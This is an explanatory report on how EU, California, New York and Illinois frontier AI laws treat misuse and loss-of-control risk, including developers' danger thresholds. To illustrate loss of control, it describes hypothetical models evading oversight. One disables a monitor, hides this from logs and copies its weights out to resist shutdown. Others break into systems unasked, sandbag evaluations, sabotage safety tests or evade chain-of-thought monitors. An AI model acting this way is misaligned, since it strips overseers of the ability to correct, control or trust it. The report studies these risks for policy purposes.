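# How frontier AI laws treat loss-of-control risk and misuse risk: duties, costs and effects

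## The laws, the developers they bind, and the two kinds of risk

Frontier AI laws require the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and limit the severe harms those models could cause. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The European Union passed its law in 2024, California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The duties cover large-scale harm, such as an attack that kills dozens of people. Everyday faults, such as wrong or biased answers, mostly fall under other rules.

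All four laws address two kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause severe harm. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The California legislature made much the same distinction in its law's opening findings, where it expressed concern about "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

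### One example of each risk

Suppose a man with two years of university biology wants to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. On his own, he would probably get stuck in the laboratory. A model that answers his questions as an experienced virologist would, and explains why his last attempt failed, gives him an ability he lacked, which specialists call uplift. The model is doing what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user's aim. A developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts, and guard the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) against thieves who would remove its refusals.

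Suppose a developer has its own new model write and run software inside the company. A monitoring program keeps interrupting a long job that engineers gave the model, so the model disables the monitor, leaves that step out of its logs, and copies its weights to an outside server so that a shutdown would not end the work. No one asked it to do any of this. A filter on the public chat product would not help, because there is no malicious user and perhaps no outside user at all. The cause here is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Loss of control can also have more ordinary causes. A company might give a model so much access, and keep so few records, that no one could stop it in time once something went wrong.

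The two examples call for different work. Testers judging the first need to know what a determined person could do with the model. Testers judging the second also need to know what the model tends to do when it has the chance and nobody is watching. Some work addresses both risks. For example, security that prevents people from stealing the model's weights may also prevent the model from copying itself elsewhere. But much of the work done for one risk does not help with the other.

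Cyber risk can involve misuse or loss of control. A criminal gang that directs a model to find weak points in a hospital's network is misusing it. A model that breaks into another company's servers because the data there would help with its assigned task has escaped control. A case falls between the two when a person gives a model a hostile instruction and then stops watching, because the intent is human but no human supervises the attack. The state laws cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to compliance with the AI Act, lists cyber offence as a separate risk alongside loss of control. A comparison will therefore show more emphasis on misuse if it counts all cyber risk as misuse than if it counts autonomous attacks as loss of control.

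### Who is in scope

All four regimes cover developers mainly according to the amount of computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before a model exists. The comparison below is based on the text of the state statutes and the account of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and compares these laws.

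| Regime | Developers in scope | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Act presumes this above 10^25 FLOP. No revenue threshold | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and limit systemic risks; keep models secure; track and report serious incidents. The Code adds a framework, a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and internal governance |
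| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties need annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 | Framework, model reports and internal-use summaries, with more detail in the framework; incident reports within 72 hours; a disclosure statement every two years |
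| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower protection; incident reports within 72 hours; a yearly disclosure statement; a yearly independent audit |

"Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 51 covers which models fall into that class. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model belongs there. METR notes that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. That discretion may matter a good deal. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote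 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be in scope. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

The state threshold is ten times higher, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train falls under the EU presumption but outside all three state laws. California, New York and Illinois all count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The revenue test combines the revenue of the developer and its affiliates over the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer below $500 million still has to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents, but it does not have to write a framework. These figures can change, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

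The compute and revenue criteria that bring a developer into scope don't distinguish misuse from loss of control, so a developer comes into scope for both risks at once, whatever its model can do. If the laws favour one risk, the cause must lie in the duties or in what it takes to meet them.

The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". A company that offers one model across the United States is unlikely to keep a separate safety process for each state.

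### How each text binds

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. Article 55 sets the duties for models with systemic risk in broad terms, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice that fill in the detail. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) supplies this detail. A company that signs agrees that, before it puts a model on the EU market, it will identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable by criteria it has set out and justified in advance. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

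Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a general expectation that signatories would also face less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, as it said it would in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

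Meta declined to sign the Code, but the Act still binds it. Article 55, which METR quotes, requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A signatory can show that it carried out the Code's measures, whereas Meta has to show that its own measures are adequate for both loss of control and misuse. The Commission will very likely have the Code in mind when it assesses them, but Meta is not obliged to copy the Code measure by measure.

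California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, a document that states how the company assesses and limits severe risks. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself, but it faces a civil penalty if it fails to follow its framework.

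California's SB 53 applies to both risks, but the strength of the duty on each depends heavily on what the developer chose to write in its framework. Suppose a framework promises outside testing before the release of any model that passes a stated bioweapons threshold. A developer that skips the test has broken the law. If the same framework has only a loose paragraph on loss of control, with a promise to "monitor developments", the developer could do very little that would violate it. SB 53 also lets the developer make material changes to the framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

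New York and Illinois adopted the same structure, with small differences. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's wording and adds the audit. Its framework and audit duties start in 2028, but its section on model reports has no later start date. In 2027, a large developer therefore appears to owe summaries of assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should rarely matter in practice, since the same companies will already have frameworks under the California and New York laws.

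Like the state laws, the Code lets signatories define their own risk tiers. But while the state laws mostly require developers to do what they have said they will do, the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and an explicit decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The position in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change with the most practical effect is a delay for many "high-risk" systems under a different part of the Act, which covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also widen the AI Office's enforcement role. Enforcement against frontier developers began on schedule in August. Their duties had taken effect a year earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

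New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect with a version much closer to California's law, so the 2025 text no longer shows what developers must do. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, verified on 10 November 2026, still listed the start date as 1 January 2027.

Whether the federal government will displace the state laws is less settled. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to "wrest control of AI regulation away from the states", according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal statute. But an executive order cannot override a state law, which takes an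 act of Congress or a court ruling. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass anything similar.

The state laws leave room for a federal standard. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, would accept a federal standard in place of the whole Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

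Outside these four regimes, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a general duty to identify, assess and reduce risks from systems above a compute threshold, without separate duties for misuse and loss of control. China's binding rules on generative AI services date from 2023 and deal mainly with the content those services produce for the public.

### The claim about resources

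Binding rules of this kind may pull developers' resources (money, staff time and computing power) toward misuse risk rather than loss-of-control risk. This is somewhat plausible at first, because it is easier to write down what would count as dangerous help with a pathogen than what would count as a dangerous tendency to deceive. The claim could be true in three separate ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

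The legal texts may contain more on misuse than on loss of control, or state it more exactly. Readers can check this by comparing how the definitions, tests, safeguards and reports apply to each risk. Equal wording would count against this version of the claim, though under the state laws the wording of the company's own framework matters at least as much as the wording of the statute.

Compliance may also cost more for misuse risk than for loss-of-control risk, even where the law's text treats them alike. For example, a law could require tests for both, but a biological test might need laboratory specialists while a test for deceptive behaviour might need mostly computing time. Cost figures are hard to interpret, however, because low spending on loss of control might mean that the work is cheap or that developers are doing very little of it.

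Breaches may also be easier to prove for misuse than for loss of control. A company that fears a penalty has reason to put its effort where a regulator could prove a failure. If a developer promised a particular test and never ran it, its records would show that. Whether it looked hard enough for hidden tendencies in a model is much more a matter of judgment, and a regulator might hesitate to argue that in court. This could shift spending toward misuse even if the laws treated both risks equally and the costs were the same.

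A further difficulty applies to all three. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 made them compulsory. A company that spent mostly on preventing misuse in 2024 and still does in 2026 may be following its own earlier judgment or its customers' worries, and the law may not have affected its spending. Evidence that the laws pull developers toward one risk has to show that the balance of spending changed after the rules arrived, or give good reason to think it would have changed the other way without them.

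## How each law defines the harms it covers

A developer's duties cover only the harms that a law defines, so the definitions could tilt a law toward misuse over loss of control. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine and includes a procedure for finding others. California's SB 53 covers three things a model might do, but only where they could cause a very large amount of harm. The two texts differ most on misuse. The Code covers the manipulation of large populations and cyberattacks that criminals run with a model's help, while SB 53's definition leaves out both.

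### The four risks in the Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, put the four risks in Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter:

- CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear): enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds.
- Loss of control: humans losing reliable control of a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
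- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

The CBRN and cyber entries both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which describes uplift without using the word. The manipulation entry doesn't mention malicious actors, but it would easily cover a political operative who uses a model to mislead voters. Three of the four entries therefore deal mainly with misuse.

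That count is weak evidence that the Code emphasises one kind of risk over the other, because the entries differ widely in breadth. The loss-of-control entry sets no minimum damage, and it applies as soon as people cannot *reliably* direct or stop a model. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents this definition alongside the Code's. A model that ignored one shutdown command in ten would probably meet the Code's definition but fall well short of the Report's.

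Risks listed in Appendix 1.4 count as systemic. For any other risk, a signatory starts from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under Appendix 1.2, the risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Appendix 1.2 adds six features that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse.

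A signatory could drop a privacy risk by arguing that it fails one of these tests, but it cannot drop loss of control this way. It has to examine that risk first, though it may still conclude that its own model poses very little of it. This requirement is useful because some developers might otherwise have set loss of control aside as too speculative.

### The Code's list of risk sources

Appendix 1.3 gives signatories a list of possible sources of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues divided it into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's tendencies), and 13 other factors, such as the model's access to tools and how its developer releases it.

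About half of the capabilities are ones a model would need to escape control. They include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, self-replicating and automating AI research. One entry covers a model's ability to reason about itself, including detecting when someone is testing it. Help with weapons and help with hacking each have one entry.

The list of propensities starts with misalignment with human intent and later includes power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. It also includes more ordinary faults, such as bias, unreliability and a tendency to make things up. Most of the entries about misuse are among the 13 other factors. These entries cover how easily someone could remove a model's guardrails or steal the model, and how many malicious actors there are, with what capacity and motivation.

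Signatories use these lists to identify risks, but the lists do not create a separate duty for each entry. Signatories must already treat loss of control as a risk, so the lists mostly help them work out how it could happen. Measure 2.2 of the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for every risk identified. A signatory whose loss-of-control scenarios covered crashed servers and lost passwords, but not a model deceiving its overseers, would struggle to call them appropriate, because the Code names deception as a possible cause.

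SB 53 has no comparable list. It defines catastrophic risk by what a model does in the harmful incident, without specifying why the model does it.

### California's three limbs

Section 22757.11(c) of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a certain kind of incident. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of it, must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must arise from one incident, in which a frontier model does at least one of three things, which lawyers would call the limbs of the definition:

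- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon (the weapons limb).
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (the unsupervised-conduct limb).
- It evades the control of its developer or user (the evasion limb).

SB 53's condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes. For example, a gang might use a model to write its ransomware but choose the hospitals, launch the attack and negotiate the ransoms itself. Even if the damage came to $3 billion, the risk of this attack would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because humans ran it throughout. Under the Code, it is close to the central case of cyber offence. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking without this limit, but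 developers' duties depend on the definition.

The weapons part of the definition is therefore the only part that is clearly about misuse. The part on unsupervised conduct can cover a person who tells an agent (a model that takes actions on its own) to attack a company and then leaves it unsupervised, but it also covers an agent that attacks on its own initiative.

SB 53 does not define "meaningful" supervision, so it is unclear how much supervision takes an attack outside the law's definition. A criminal who approves every target is plainly supervising the attack, but one who reads a summary each evening may not be. This ambiguity matters more as agents improve, because criminals will have less reason to watch them, and attacks that are now outside the definition will begin to fall within it.

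The evasion clause refers to the control of the developer *or user*, so it could cover an agent that ignores its user's order to stop, even if the developer could still switch the model off.

### What the threshold leaves out

The damage threshold does little to narrow the weapons part of the definition, because people worry about AI and pathogens mainly because an outbreak could kill far more than 50 people. The threshold excludes a single poisoning, which was never the main concern.

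Its effect on loss of control is greater. A model could copy its own weights to an outside server, or switch off the program monitoring it, without hurting anyone. Barrett and colleagues report that some specialists consider losing control of an AI system a harm in its own right, whatever follows, but that the more common view treats it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. SB 53 follows the second view, since evasion counts only if it could contribute to mass casualties or enormous losses. The Code is closer to the first, though signatories must still consider how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.

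An escape that causes no harm still matters under SB 53, because the definition covers foreseeable risks and doesn't require 50 deaths to have occurred. An escape during testing may be good evidence that a worse one is foreseeable. But the developer makes that judgment, and it will find it easier to dismiss a chain of events that has never happened than one with a precedent.

The single-incident requirement also excludes slower losses of control. Barrett and colleagues describe an accumulative kind, in which small failures build up over years, and a passive kind, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Neither produces an obvious incident. A model that nobody watches has not evaded anyone either, although criminal conduct by the model could fall under the unsupervised-conduct limb. The Code's entry covers both kinds more naturally because it depends on whether humans have lost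 the ability to direct the model, regardless of whether the model took that ability from them.

The same requirement also limits coverage of some other harms. A thousand thefts of $2 million each by unsupervised agents would total $2 billion but might fall outside the definition unless a court treated them as one incident.

### "Materially contribute" and the exclusions

The words "materially contribute" raise a question of causation that is harder to answer for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker also relies on his own skills, money, equipment and other sources of advice. A developer can accept that its model answered some of his questions but argue that he would have succeeded without the answers. Resolving that dispute requires an estimate of the model's uplift. When an AI agent carries out an attack itself, its contribution is usually obvious. Causation is similarly hard to establish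 for loss of control only when the chain of events is long, such as when a model's bad work today causes harm through a different model next year.

The phrase appears again in an exclusion for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion would protect a developer whose model only cleaned up the output of someone else's hacking tool. It should not protect the developer of an agent just because the agent caused harm through ordinary programs, since the model chose the steps.

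Another exclusion removes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This narrows the weapons limb considerably. For example, the exclusion covers a published laboratory protocol that a model recites, but probably not a model's explanation of why a culture in a photograph failed, because no textbook contains that answer. If a model combines scattered facts from 40 papers into one clear procedure, a developer could argue either way over whether the form is "substantially similar", because the facts were public but the procedure was not.

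The exclusion barely affects loss of control, because the harm comes from what the model does. An agent that enters a company's network through a publicly documented flaw has still broken in. The possible objection that an agent's commands are also "information" it outputs looks weak, because the relevant limbs cover unsupervised conduct and evasion.

Appendix 1.4 of the Code has no exclusion for public information. Its requirement that a model *significantly* lower the barriers for attackers would often have the same effect as an exclusion, since a model that only repeats what a search engine finds lowers them very little. SB 53's remaining exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, applies equally to loss-of-control and misuse risk.

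### Five cases under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to five cases. The classifications are based on an interpretation of the wording, and a court or the EU's AI Office could interpret it differently. For SB 53, every "yes" also assumes that harm above the threshold is foreseeable.

| Case | Kind of risk | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice toward making a pathogen | Misuse | Yes: CBRN | Yes: weapons limb, if the help is expert-level and not already public |
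| Criminals run a ransomware campaign with exploits that a model wrote | Misuse | Yes: cyber offence, if large-scale and sophisticated | No: humans direct the attack |
| An agent breaks into an outside company unasked | Loss of control | Yes: loss of control, and possibly cyber offence | Yes: unsupervised-conduct limb, and possibly the evasion limb |
| A model underperforms on purpose in a test | Loss of control, though it can hide misuse risk | Yes: loss of control, as a form of deception | Doubtful: at most a sign that later evasion is foreseeable |
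| A model sabotages safety research | Loss of control | Yes: loss of control, through misalignment | Doubtful: perhaps evasion, but any mass harm is remote |

If the agent that breaks into a company stole a few files for its task, a developer could reasonably say that the incident came nowhere near the $1 billion threshold. The developer would then need to ask whether the same behaviour at a bank or a power company could have reached it. The Code does not tie loss of control to the size of the loss in this way.

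Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, harms no one directly, but it damages the evidence a developer relies on. The glossary of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave as an example of deception a model that detects it is being evaluated and does worse than it could. Sandbagging also shows why loss-of-control risk and misuse risk cannot always be separated. If a model hides its knowledge of virology, the developer will underestimate the danger that a person could misuse it, and may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

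Sabotage of safety research is even further from the incidents SB 53 describes. Suppose a developer asks a model to write tests for its successor, and the model quietly makes them easier to pass. Mass harm would follow only if the developer trusted the tests and released the successor, and the successor then did something catastrophic. A developer could say in good faith that it did not foresee all this. The Code requires less, because its loss-of-control entry names misalignment and deception as possible causes, and a model that corrupts its developer's tests shows both.

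SB 53 separately lists incidents that developers must report, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but this list does not widen the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 covers loss of control only where mass harm is foreseeable, while the Code also covers the earlier behaviour that would lead to that harm, even though SB 53 gives loss of control more of its headings. The Code also covers human-run cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, two large areas of misuse that SB 53 leaves out. None of the three parts of SB 53's definition mentions manipulation, though an agent that defrauded people without supervision could fall under the part on unsupervised conduct. Developers that have signed the Code must assess both areas anyway, so the gaps in SB 53's definition may change little for companies bound by both texts.

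### How the drafters arrived at four risks

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The draft listed six types of systemic risk. Five were cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation and the automated use of models for AI research (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*). The sixth was large-scale discrimination, which Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as illegal discrimination against individuals and communities.

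The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five risks. The drafters merged automated AI research into a risk they now called "loss of human oversight", and kept discrimination but noted that it excluded intentional misuse. In the third draft, they cut the list to the current four and moved discrimination to a list of optional risks.

The wording of the surviving entries also changed. The second draft tied loss of oversight to threats to public safety or to other systemic risks. The third draft referred to an inability to control models "that may result in large-scale safety or security threats". The final text dropped that condition, so losing reliable control is now enough on its own. The final cyber entry also explicitly mentions malicious actors, whereas the third draft only listed techniques such as automated discovery of weak points.

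The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did raise the possibility of treating the two kinds of risk differently. Its opening principles state that measures might need to distinguish intentional from unintentional risks, "including instances of misalignment".

### Extreme risks against fundamental rights

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes considerable tension during the drafting of the Code between people who wanted it to concentrate on extreme harms and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. Misuse and loss of control both counted as extreme harms in this dispute.

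After the move to an optional list in March 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained in a letter to the Commission that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the draft had also downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

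CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' reason for the change, which was that they thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with these risks better. CDT, a digital rights organisation, replied that those laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover a company that only develops models. The AI Act's own rights protections mostly bind companies that build products on a model, and those companies may be unable to fix a fault in the model.

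Much of the dispute was about the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings and conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. Weapons risks can pass that test if newer models help attackers much more than older ones do. Loss of control very likely passes too, because weaker models are worse at planning and at evading oversight. Discrimination is less likely to pass, since older models discriminate as well. CDT disputed this, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better and could also be more prejudiced against it.

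The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess the four specified risks and are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. Appendix 1.1 now lists non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples that signatories must draw on. The co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act accepted the result as a balance between industry's concerns and civil society's demands, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. But Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give these other risks much attention in practice alongside the four specified ones.

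## Danger thresholds and the company frameworks that set them

After identifying a risk, a developer must decide how dangerous a model has to become before ordinary precautions are no longer enough. The Code and the state laws leave that threshold to the developer, but both call for it to be defined by what a model can do. This works well for misuse but less well for loss of control, because whether a model escapes also depends on what it tends to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this difficulty in different ways.

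### What the Code's Measure 4.1 demands

The Code calls its thresholds systemic risk tiers. In Measure 4.1, Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for them. Each tier must describe a level of model capability, although a signatory may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable. At least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory's framework must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the signatory will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached.

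Under Measure 4.1, a signatory that finds tiers unsuitable may use another test of acceptability, but only for risks outside the four specified in Appendix 1.4. A company assessing discrimination could, for example, set a maximum gap in error rates between groups. Loss of control is one of the four, so a company assessing it must write capability tiers even if it considers them a poor fit. It can add other criteria, such as a rule against running a model whose monitors see less than 99% of its actions.

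When a signatory compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about its tests, its safeguards and the sources of the risk, which include the model's propensities. A signatory whose loss-of-control tiers mentioned only ability would still have to allow for uncertainty about propensities, though the Code gives no figure for how much.

Measure 4.1 applies to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as signatories. Meta, which did not sign, could use a quite different criterion for loss of control if it persuaded the Commission that the criterion was adequate.

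### California's shorter provision

SB 53 covers thresholds in one item of its list of framework topics. That item, section 22757.12(a)(2) in the copy that AGORA archived, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer may use several tiers but doesn't have to. The item doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable, or at least one of them to be a threshold the model has yet to reach.

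Unlike the Code, the item also doesn't require tiers for each risk. A framework with no threshold for evading control would be hard to defend, since evasion is one of the three parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But a framework with four detailed bioweapons thresholds and one vague sentence about evasion probably complies.

SB 53 separately requires a developer to describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. That requirement doesn't mention capabilities, so a developer can address this part of loss of control through propensities, monitoring or anything else it thinks relevant, without having to set a threshold.

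### Why capability fits misuse better

In a misuse case the harmful intent comes from the user, so the developer only has to find out how much the model could help. With enough specialists and time, testers can measure that capability at least roughly.

Loss of control requires a model that is able to escape, has the opportunity, and has some tendency to take it. Suppose two models can both disable a monitoring program unnoticed, but over 10,000 long jobs, one never tries and the other tries 40 times. A tier based only on ability would include both, and the second would stay there even if its developer spent a year training it not to try. Reaching the tier might trigger useful safeguards, but it wouldn't show whether the training had worked.

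Capability tiers are still useful for loss of control while models are weak. If a model can't get past its monitors, a developer can rule out the risk without measuring the model's tendencies. For this reason, Anthropic expects in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that early arguments for a model's safety can "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once models pass the tier, every later model will probably pass it too, so developers can no longer rule out the risk this way.

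Developers have mostly responded by using proxies, such as how long a model can work without help, whether it could sabotage a project unnoticed, or how much AI research it could do by itself. Each is plausibly linked to loss of control. For instance, a model that does most of a company's research has many chances to influence how the company trains the next model. But a threshold for research ability doesn't measure obedience, so it would cover a brilliant model that is entirely obedient and might miss a mediocre one that regularly disables monitors.

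### OpenAI's tiers

The published text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under SB 53, but only a summary of its fuller framework under the Code. The AI Office may therefore have more detail than OpenAI has published.

OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. A model reaches the second CBRN tier when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Without the fixed date, the threshold would become harder to reach as public tools improved. A tester could apply this definition by recruiting people with basic training, giving half of them the model, and comparing how far each group got.

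The second loss-of-control tier is harder to turn into a test. It describes a model whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long, complex tasks, and which can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). OpenAI doesn't state whether a model must meet both parts, whereas its top tiers for cyber offence and CBRN have an explicit "or" between their two parts. A model that programs at expert level but can't reliably evade detection could therefore belong to either the first or the second loss-of-control tier.

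The third tier includes models so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" evasion of human control. This is odd because Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be measurable, yet this one describes a state in which an important kind of measurement has failed. Testers could partly test for this tier by telling a model to hide something and checking whether the monitors catch it, but a model might hide better or worse when nobody has told it to.

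OpenAI itself calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially, except for risks related to AI self-improvement, in which models build better models. But none of the three tier descriptions mentions self-improvement, so it is unclear what the exception covers.

OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, but Measure 4.1 requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation. Unless the fuller framework contains manipulation tiers, the clearest shortfall in OpenAI's text concerns a misuse risk.

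OpenAI's safeguards are equally general for all the risks, and no tier has its own list of safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The company also has an older and better-known policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of dangerous capability. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for taking misalignment during internal use more seriously than the previous version, but called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also called the policy a weak commitment because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. The same objection applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

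### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, pairs its thresholds with safeguards the company itself plans to use and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The table shows the company's own plans.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's own plans |
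|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep filters at least as robust as its first ones; control access for trusted users; run bug bounties and threat intelligence; maintain security controls |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend the same protections to more uses; share the most worrying pathways with policymakers |
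| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish details of capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research; log all critical AI development; assess alignment; obtain outside review |

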